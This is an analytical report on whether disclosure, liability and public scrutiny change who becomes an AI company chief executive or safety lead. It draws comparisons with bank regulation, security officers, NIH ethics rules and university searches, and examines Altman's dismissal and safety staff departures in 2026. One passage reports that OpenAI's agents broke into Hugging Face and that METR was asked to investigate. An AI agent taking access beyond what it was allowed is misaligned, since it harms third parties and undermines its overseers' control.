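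Every senior manager, from the chief executive to the chief risk officer, has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the bank draws up a map of how the statements fit together. Some responsibilities, such as how the bank handles whistleblowers, must be assigned to a senior manager. Each manager must take "reasonable steps" to control her area, and regulators can fine or ban her if she doesn't and something goes badly wrong there. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

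Before a senior manager at a bank starts the job, she must be judged "fit and proper" for it. The bank checks her honesty, integrity and reputation, her competence, and her own finances. It must collect references from every relevant employer of the past six years, and these must disclose any misconduct. The bank then applies to the regulators, who review the documents and interview about 5% of candidates. People one level down, whose work could still do serious damage, don't need the regulators' approval, but their employer must certify each year that they remain fit and proper.

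According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), banks and insurers withdrew 98 of 1,360 applications for approval in the year to September 2020. The authority, which supervises them, had never formally rejected anybody. Some of the withdrawn candidates would presumably have failed, and if so, the process screened out people with bad records before any public decision about them. Honest candidates lose some time and a little privacy, but the regulator keeps what they disclose out of the press.

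The regime offers some evidence of how publicity affects candidates. Regulators can approve a manager for a limited time, or on the condition that the manager acquires a missing skill, but they normally have to publish a notice when they do. In four and a half years they issued 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. According to the evaluation, candidates were unwilling to accept such terms, apparently partly because of the published notice.

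The authority surveyed 140 firms in early 2020, and 120 replied. Of these, 83% said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble finding a head of operations because the post carries such broad responsibilities, and they made a similar point about chief risk officers. A few thought people had become less willing to be non-executive directors. Some found it hard to recruit from information technology, where the regime is less familiar, though those skills were scarce anyway.

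Firms tend to answer favourably when their own regulator asks whether its rules work, and the authority itself advises caution about the results. The survey also missed the most important group, the people who saw the job description and never applied. It does show that fears before 2016 of a shortage of senior bankers were exaggerated. The exceptions were the head of operations and the chief risk officer, the two executives who answer for failures that usually start in other departments.

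The evaluation also reports concerns that banks would replace each manager with a similar one to make approval easier, but it had no data to test this. Half of the firms said the regime had made their industry more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty over how much they had to document.

The regime may have scared few people because it has rarely punished anyone. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator involved, had opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine. That fine was for Jes Staley's attempt, as chief executive of Barclays, to unmask a whistleblower, and he kept his job for another three years.

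A later case was more likely to worry a safety lead. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied, without proper checks, on a supplier's assurance that it was ready. Nobody accused him of dishonesty. His fine was far smaller than the £48.65 million TSB had to pay, but the regulator also published a notice describing his mistakes in detail.

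In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposed lightening the regime while keeping its overall effect. The stated aims were to reduce burdens on business and help growth.

### Security and compliance officers after the Uber and SolarWinds cases

A company's chief information security officer protects its computers and data, and its compliance officer makes sure it follows the law. Of the people compared here, these officers are the most like a safety lead. They warn colleagues who don't report to them, rarely control the budget for fixing the problems they find, and get blamed when something goes wrong.

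In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's head of security and a former federal prosecutor, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He didn't tell the Federal Trade Commission about the breach, although it was investigating Uber's security at the time. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, who had known about the payment.

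The SolarWinds case worried security officers for a different reason. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that went out to some 18,000 customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how good the company's security was. The agency had never before sued a security chief over a hack of his own company. Its evidence included an internal presentation in which Brown had warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

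Sullivan's conviction should mainly deter people who would hide a breach from investigators, since an honest candidate can avoid his fate by telling the truth. In the acceptance inequality, the conviction raised *qL*, the expected loss from hidden misconduct. The suit against Brown raised *e*, the cost that falls on everyone, and arguably raised it most for conscientious people. A security chief who writes blunt warnings creates a record that lawyers can later compare with the company's cheerful public statements, while one who never looks very hard for problems creates no such record. If candidates read the case this way, it deters the people a company should want in the post. The SEC, however, accused Brown of letting the public statements stand, not of writing the warnings.

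Compliance officers faced personal liability earlier. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes office fined Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of MoneyGram, $1 million for failing to stop fraudsters from using the company to collect money from their victims. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies. The SEC has said that it generally pursues compliance officers only if they took part in the misconduct, misled investigators or failed wholesale at the job. That should reassure careful officers, although the SEC decides what counts as a wholesale failure.

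Proofpoint, a company that sells security software, surveyed 1,600 security officers in 2024. Two-thirds said they were concerned about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join a company that didn't insure them against it. The second answer suggests that many would take the job if the company carried the risk.

Security chiefs are the closest match for safety leads, but the data on them are the weakest. There seems to be no good evidence on how many left or declined a post because of the Uber or SolarWinds cases. The posts have clearly not emptied, and Brown stayed at SolarWinds throughout. A proper study would need a comparison like the one in India, between companies or states where security chiefs became liable and others where they did not, but the American cases affected all security chiefs at once.

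### Scientists who had to give up consulting

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, offers a rare chance to compare what people said they would do with what they did. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that some of its senior scientists had taken large consulting fees from drug companies. In February 2005 the agency banned staff from consulting for such companies and sharply restricted the shares they could own. After protests, it relaxed the share limits that August but kept the consulting ban. Unlike a disclosure law, the new rules cost money to staff who had followed the old ones and hidden nothing.

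A body representing NIH scientists warned that the rules would drive away current and future staff. Relias Media's *NIH's new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house* reports that James Battey, who ran one of the institutes and the agency's stem cell programme, announced almost at once that he would leave because a family trust would have broken the rules, but then changed his mind.

NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results* summarizes the responses of about 8,000 employees to a survey on the rules. Among them, 56% expected the rules to hurt recruitment and 55% expected them to hurt retention. But when asked about their own careers, 67% said the rules made no difference and 19% said they helped. The agency's personnel records for 2005 showed no change in the rate at which its scientists resigned or retired.

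People apparently thought their colleagues would mind more than they did themselves. Some of the gap arose because many of the 8,000 were not scientists and had no consulting to lose. Scientists, and anyone who had to sell shares or drop outside work, were considerably more pessimistic. But the resignation figures, which cover only scientists, did not change.

The resignation figures don't settle the matter, though. A steady total could hide the loss of a few top scientists, whom an agency like this would miss most, and one year may be too short for someone with a laboratory and a pension to find another job. Resignation rates also exclude young researchers who went straight to drug companies instead of joining the agency. The agency planned to survey senior scientists who had left since February 2005, as well as potential recruits.

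The scientists who stayed changed their conduct but still objected to the rules. By the winter of 2008, the share of research faculty who consulted for industry had fallen from 33% to 8%, and 80% called the rules too restrictive. They published as many papers as before. IDA, a research institute that works for the American government, later reviewed the wider literature on federal ethics rules and found that claims that the rules had driven scientists away rested mostly on anecdote.

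This is less encouraging for AI companies, because some of their safety leads have far more to lose than government scientists did. A scientist at the NIH gave up perhaps tens of thousands of dollars a year and kept a secure job with a generous research budget. If a law made safety leads sell their shares in their employer, some would give up many millions.

### University presidents and published shortlists

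The rules described so far apply to people who already have the job, but some American states have also revealed who applied for it. Until March 2022, anyone who applied to run a public university in Florida had to let the state publish their name, according to BestColleges' *Inside the (Secret) Process of Selecting a University President* (2022). The EDU Ledger's *Open Searches, Closed Doors* reports that Florida now names only the finalists, at least 21 days before the last round of interviews. Most universities elsewhere have also moved towards secrecy since about 2000.

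Applicants bear this exposure whether or not they get the job, like the burden of running for office in Caselli and Morelli's model. It is also much greater for some applicants than for others. When a sitting president appears on another university's list, her own trustees and donors learn that she wants to leave, while a president who has retired or just lost her job has no trustees or donors to offend.

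Recruiters say this happens. In an article on the website of ACTA, a group that advises university trustees, one search consultant claimed that three sitting presidents he had recruited to Clemson, Ohio State and Auburn would never have entered a public search. Another said that the only presidents who do so have been fired or work at lesser universities. The reporter contacted all three presidents, but only Clemson's replied, through a spokesman who said only that the confidential process had worked well from the president's perspective.

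Search consultants are paid to run confidential searches, so they have a financial interest in defending them. *The Increasingly High Price of Confidentiality* finds no evidence beyond their "self-interested reports" that secrecy brings stronger candidates or more successful presidents. Student Press Law Center's *Searching in secret* (2018) quotes the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) making a similar complaint. But the professors have not shown that openness does no harm, and they have an interest too, since an open search gives them a say. An AAUP article argues that a president chosen in secret arrives with weaker standing on campus and may never have visited it before being appointed. That is a reasonable point about how well the president will do in the job, but it doesn't address whether secrecy attracts stronger candidates.

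Florida's change of law is a weak test of the effects of secrecy, because it has led to only a handful of appointments and politics has shaped several of them. Even if secrecy attracted stronger academics, the people choosing presidents did not always want them. The first president the University of Florida chose under the new law was Ben Sasse, a sitting US senator, who left after 17 months.

The same university's next search shows why a sitting president might be nervous. In May 2025 it named Santa Ono, president of the University of Michigan, as its only finalist, and he gave up his post in Michigan. Activists and politicians then went through his past statements on diversity, and in June the state's board of governors rejected him by ten votes to six, leaving him with neither presidency. One case can't show how often this happens, but most university presidents have probably heard about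 it.

No law requires an AI company to reveal whom it is considering as its next chief executive, but reporters sometimes find out. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over, and the press reported this within days. The report did not harm Amodei, who had co-founded his own company, but a deputy at a rival company might have found the approach harder to explain at work.

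### How close the comparisons come

Whether people left seems to have depended a good deal on whether someone else could compensate them for the risk or insure them against it. American companies paid their directors more, insured them, and filled the seats. In India, where pay was capped and insurance had large gaps, liability drove out both experts and directors with poor attendance, while the better-paid directors mostly stayed. A frontier AI company can afford almost any fine or legal bill that the law lets it pay, but it can't serve someone's prison sentence or restore their reputation after a public notice about their mistakes.

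Predictions of mass departures were wrong wherever anyone could check them. Similar warnings from AI companies therefore deserve scepticism, but less when they concern safety leads, because British banks had the most trouble filling posts that carry responsibility for other people's failures, and nobody has yet counted the security chiefs who quietly turned down jobs.

| Rule or event | Who left or declined | Quality of evidence | Likeness to an AI company |
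|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, US, 2002 | Sitting executives, replaced by retired ones, lawyers and newcomers | Fair: large sample, but demand rose at the same time | Good for outside directors, weaker where founders control the votes |
| Companies Act, India, 2013 | Experts and poor attenders, mostly in the first year | Good: executives as a comparison group, but other reforms at the same time | Good for outside directors, who can't see everything |
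| Senior Managers Regime, UK, 2016 | Few people, with some trouble finding risk and operations chiefs | Weak: the regulator's own survey of firms | Very good for chief executives and safety leads |
| Uber and SolarWinds cases, US, 2022 and 2023 | Unknown, though many security chiefs say they are worried | Very weak: opinion surveys only | Best match for safety leads |
| Ethics rules at the NIH, US, 2005 | No change in scientists' resignations or retirements | Fair on departures, none on people who never applied | Moderate: similar experts, far less money at stake |
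| Published names of applicants, Florida, until 2022 | Sitting presidents, according to recruiters | Very weak: claims from interested parties | Moderate for hired chief executives, poor for founders |

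## Which traits would scrutiny favour among chief executives of AI companies?

Scrutiny can end a chief executive's tenure in two ways. The chief executive may resign because the job no longer seems worth the exposure, or people with the power to dismiss them may do so because of what scrutiny reveals. At most frontier AI companies, few people have that power, and some of those who do are founders.

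### Who could dismiss a chief executive?

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a single special share, which belongs to a company they jointly own. They had no extra votes before the listing and wanted them partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the share, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and a founder who gave away 98% of their ordinary stock would still help decide how its votes are cast. The share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

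The special share carries no vote on the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The trustees, who should have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). If they lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would need their four directors to dismiss him, presumably by outvoting the other three.

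An empty seat could remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, shortly before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left three directors on each side, and that the chief executive had the right to break ties.

Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. In the original design, a large enough majority of them could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz reads the new arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that he approves of an override because trustees who fear removal won't go too far (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). The same fear would presumably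 make them hesitate to remove a popular chief executive. Anthropic also describes itself in its prospectus as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is not required to have a majority of independent directors.

The other companies differ a good deal:

| Company | Who has control | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The co-founders on general matters, the trust for most board seats | The board, if the trust's directors agree |
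| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's management |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg could then replace |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes in its parent, SpaceX | The board, which Musk could then replace |

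OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company. Fried doubts that the foundation restrains Altman much, because Altman chose the current board and nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Stokel-Walker notes that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

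### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board was unusually free to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 because it belonged to a nonprofit and answered to no shareholders. It also had plenty of information about him. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was no single cause for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, then the technology chief, said he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman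 sowed 'chaos'*). Altman blamed misunderstandings and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The directors published almost none of this at the time, and OpenAI's announcement (2023) contained no examples. Microsoft then said it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for two days, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board then agreed to take Altman back.

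Publishing Sutskever's evidence on the first day might not have been enough for the directors to win. Sutskever and Murati knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, yet both signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. In 2026 the public heard the allegations in detail under oath, and Altman still kept his job. Musk had asked the court to remove him, but the jury ruled against Musk.

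The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and read more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had neither made a full inquiry nor given him a chance to respond. Someone could therefore know all the facts and still think he should have stayed. The public can't check the review's findings because, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), OpenAI released only a summary.

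One case can't prove much, but this one suggests that evidence of bad conduct is not enough to remove a leader whom staff and investors consider essential. They also have to believe that the company will survive the change. Fried thinks the attempt to remove Altman backfired, since he stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. Employees still have influence at OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a later dispute that Brockman lost to the staff. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal way to do what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to quit.

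### Founders, successors and newcomers

Voting control protects founders from dismissal, but they may still step down if they dislike the job. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 and kept their votes. Scrutiny could lead founders of AI companies who dislike publicity to do the same, leaving a hired chief executive to answer reporters' questions while they keep control of the company.

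There is little sign so far that scrutiny has pushed out the founders who run these companies. Altman stayed through a trial about his character, and Musk brought that case himself. The founders still in charge have already accepted years of exposure, and those who minded it most have probably left or never started. Disclosure may still change how the remaining founders behave, but it will probably have little effect on which of them stay.

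A founder without extra voting rights is more vulnerable to removal. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after leading the chipmaker Nvidia for 33 years. The day before, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the board was preparing to remove him, according to *More Bad News for NVIDIA* (Phillips, 2026). The company gave no reason for the resignation, so outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure of any kind played a part. Nvidia must now find a successor under close public attention, and its finance chief is in charge until it does.

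Selection should be strongest among such successors. They have no controlling votes and usually no fortune in the company's shares, and they can read about what happened to their predecessor before accepting the job. Founder control therefore makes scrutiny largely irrelevant to who runs Meta today, but not to who will run it after Zuckerberg. Founder control will still matter then, because founders may choose their successors. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor worries that the founders' votes could effectively outweigh Anthropic's trust. The choice of Amodei's successor would be an early test of this.

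People who start new AI companies face almost none of these rules at first, and they can arrange to keep control later. Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg. If scrutiny makes being a hired chief executive less attractive, some able people may prefer to found a company where nobody can dismiss them.

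The evidence on which traits would help a candidate under such scrutiny is mostly indirect. It comes from other jobs and a few episodes at AI companies.

### Tolerance of exposure

Lawsuits and press coverage favour people who can bear strangers reading their messages. During his brief removal in 2023, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became evidence at the trial and then a popular joke online.

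Some of this exposure puts executives in physical danger. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's house. Police charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and found a manifesto that called for killing AI chief executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. Five days later a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". That incident ended without violence or an arrest, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026). Their article, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, also describes an online threat to skin the children of Anthropic employees, allegedly made by a man who had applied to the company under a false name.

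No disclosure law seems to have caused these incidents. The executives were already famous, and the safety laws don't require anyone to disclose a home address. Even Anthropic's prospectus gives only a private mailbox in San Francisco as its head office address. But a less famous successor would have more privacy to lose. The studies of Italian and Swedish politicians suggest that violence changes who is willing to hold office, and there is no obvious reason why executives with young children would respond differently.

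Scrutiny plausibly favours thick-skinned people, though the best evidence concerns those who stay away, such as the educated candidates who didn't run for mayor in Peru after a recall. This would probably have both good and bad effects on safety. A chief executive who delays a model while competitors release theirs will get a lot of abuse from customers and shareholders, and has to be able to ignore it. But someone who doesn't care what people think has little reason to behave better when people are watching. If scrutiny leaves only such people in charge, it will do less to improve how leaders behave.

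### Private wealth

Rich candidates can hire their own lawyers and guards, so personal liability and public hostility deter them less. In India, the best-paid directors were the least likely to resign when they became liable for their companies' wrongdoing. AI companies can remove much of this advantage by paying for lawyers and guards themselves. By July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were spending millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). Dunham (2026) reports in *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* that such protection is becoming a standard part of executive pay.

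Publishing what leaders own probably does little to deter the rich, since a founder's fortune arouses no suspicion. Requiring leaders to sell their shares would be a much greater deterrent, and it would fall hardest on founders and early employees.

Wealth helps safety only if it makes a leader more independent, and savings held outside the company do this better than shares in it. American securities filings show a leader's stake in the company but omit other assets, so readers can tell how much the leader could lose from a delay but not how easily the leader could bear the loss.

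### Skill with the public

Being persuasive helps a chief executive more when keeping the job depends on what employees, investors and reporters think. Altman's return in 2023 is the clearest example, since his support outweighed the board's legal power. Fried said that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

German members of parliament adapted in a similar way when their outside earnings became public, and apparently used those earnings to impress their own voters. Neither case shows that scrutiny changes who gets chosen, because Altman was already in the post and the German study measured an effect on behaviour. It is a reasonable guess that scrutiny favours polished people, but nobody seems to have tested it well.

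The traits that scrutiny favours should depend on how a company or regulator gathers information. Charm and skill at performing help a candidate most in a televised hearing, less in an interview, and least in a confidential check of references and past decisions, like the one British banks must carry out before appointing a senior manager.

A persuasive leader could use that skill to win over investors who object to a six-month delay, or to convince worried staff that a hurried set of tests was good enough. A board can therefore infer very little about a candidate's approach to safety from how well they perform in public. Directors who choose a chief executive partly for how they will look on television may have to accept someone weaker in more important qualities.

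### Legal caution

Personal liability and the risk of court discovery favour people who are careful about what they say and write. Half of British financial firms described a similar effect, saying that personal responsibility had made their industry more risk-averse.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how this caution affects what a company says about danger. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as investors would expect, since a company might be sued for leaving out a major risk. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible and understates how much it would give up for safety. A promise to sacrifice profits could frighten investors or give them grounds to sue later. This caution is a behaviour effect, since the people who run Anthropic had not changed. It could become a selection effect if boards come to prefer candidates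 who are naturally this cautious in what they say.

A chief executive who is careful about the law is not necessarily careful about AI. They would probably follow the company's published safety framework closely, because breaking it could lead to a fine. But they might also approve a vague framework that is hard to break, and discourage staff from putting their worries in writing. An auditor a year later would then find full compliance with the framework but very few written records of staff concerns.

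### Candour

Supporters of disclosure usually hope it will drive out dishonest people. It did something like this among politicians when outsiders could check their declarations, as with the Indian banknotes and the Russian tax audits. It is much harder to check whether a chief executive is honest with the board. Altman's accusers relied on private conversations and on comparing what he had told different people, which is why Sutskever needed a year.

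The events at OpenAI could convince people that reporting a chief executive to the board isn't worth the risk. Altman is still chief executive, while Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove him, lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati have both left the company. Altman disputes the accusations, but the outcome would discourage future accusers about as much whether he is right or wrong.

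Current disclosure rules do little to help. Court discovery punishes people who write candid warnings as well as those who write incriminating messages, as security chiefs learned from the SolarWinds case. Threats have a similar effect. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products to a wary public. A listed company can withhold the reason its chief executive left, as Nvidia did, so the next employer may never learn of a problem.

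A rule could favour candour if it let an outsider compare what executives told the board with the company's internal records. A dishonest chief executive might lose the job because of such a check, while an honest one would only have to spend some time on it. Of these traits, candour bears most directly on safety, because directors, safety staff and regulators all depend on a chief executive's account of what a model can do and what went wrong in testing.

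### Appetite for power

People who badly want to be in charge will put up with more exposure to become chief executive. Suppose two candidates could each get 5 from another job, counting both pay and satisfaction. As chief executive, each would get 3 from pay and 4 from the work itself, and the second would get another 3 from being in control. Without exposure, the post is worth 7 to the first and 10 to the second, so both would accept. If exposure lowers the post's value by 3 for each of them, it is worth 4 to the first, who turns it down, and 7 to the second, who still accepts.

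This can happen even if no disclosure rule mentions power, because control is one of the main things the post offers. The model predicts this effect, but none of the studies of politicians or directors measured it.

The trait is common among the people who founded these companies. Altman and Musk both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive in its early years. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman, who is not a neutral witness on Musk, said that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with how difficult he was to remove.

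Disclosing a leader's wealth will not reveal a strong will to stay in control. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and the special share lets them do so without losing power. A better safeguard is a rule about who can remove a leader and when a founder's extra votes expire. A strong will to stay in control could occasionally help safety, for instance if a founder ignores shareholders who want a quick release, but the same founder could also ignore a safety team.

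### Sincere concern about risk

Scrutiny favours people who think the work might prevent a catastrophe for the same reason it favours the power-hungry. If the second candidate above had valued preventing a disaster at 3 and cared nothing for control, they would have accepted the post on the same terms. Exposure therefore selects for strong motives of both kinds, and the mix depends on which is more common among people who could do the job. Besley's model has a similar result for politicians. Someone can also hold both motives and sincerely believe that the world will be safer if they are in control.

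Concern about risk is also easy to profess, so disclosure rules that require companies to describe their attitude to risk will favour people who describe it well. Commitments that require leaders to give something up are more informative. Fried notes that Anthropic's founders could have chosen any structure, and they gave a trust the right to elect most of the board. That is decent evidence of sincerity, although it is somewhat weaker because they gave themselves extra votes before the listing.

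Disclosure could put candidates who have warned about AI's dangers at a disadvantage. A board might worry that a chief executive who once gave a high estimate of the chance of human extinction would alarm investors, or that a plaintiff's lawyer would use the estimate against the company. There is no good evidence yet on how boards treat such candidates.

Even sincere concern may not make a leader willing to accept oversight. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter point out that when Sutskever and Murati started their own AI companies, neither gave outside guardians the power to overrule investors for the sake of the mission. Both had seen first-hand what happened when OpenAI's guardians tried to use that power, and they may simply have concluded that the arrangement doesn't work.

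## Who stays and who leaves among the people in charge of safety?

A founder with enough votes can stay in charge through almost any scandal, but a company can replace its safety lead whenever it wants. Many people left safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and several publicly explained why. Their explanations are the most direct evidence available on whether scrutiny changes who does this work.

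### The departures of 2026

The people who made the news held very different jobs, and only some of them were safety leads:

| Became public | Person | Job | Safety lead? | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Yes, for one team | Resigned |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Yes | Left after a reorganisation |
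| August | Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | No | Resigned |
| September | Jacob Coxon | Researcher on model training, Anthropic | No | Resigned |
| October | Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni | Safety researchers, OpenAI | No | Dismissed |
| October | Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team, OpenAI | No | Dismissed |
| October | David Robinson | Head of transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | Yes, for that work | Resigned |

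Sharma gave the vaguest explanation. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not say what made him leave.

Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, including its tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left after the company put its safety and research teams under one person, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Chief research officer Mark Chen wrote in a memo seen by WIRED that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster. Those demands are a sensible reason to have safety staff work closely with researchers, but an equally good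 reason to have someone outside research who can tell the researchers to stop.

Other senior people left OpenAI at about the same time but drew less attention. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Joshua Achiam led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it in February and made him "chief futurist". He resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo.

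Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition, which he thinks pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He did not single out Anthropic, though he thought it was partly luck that the company had not had an accident as bad as OpenAI's.

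Coxon was harsher, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He had worked for three years on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before leaving the industry. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway. He called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

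The dismissals at OpenAI are harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what happened. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He wrote that OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email,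 which she could still access because the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it.

The three fired researchers sent a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees and posted it online. They denied mishandling information and wrote that their colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not published the details. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share a document they were not allowed to share under the procedures.

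Robinson's resignation became public two days after the dismissals did. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had prospered by trial and error and that this approach no longer works as AI gets more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

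### Exposure, protest and dismissal

There is no sign that any of these people left because they disliked public exposure. Coxon and Robinson took on much more of it by the way they resigned. But this is weak evidence that exposure doesn't drive people out, because someone who leaves for fear of reporters is unlikely to send them a statement. Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar may have left for all sorts of reasons.

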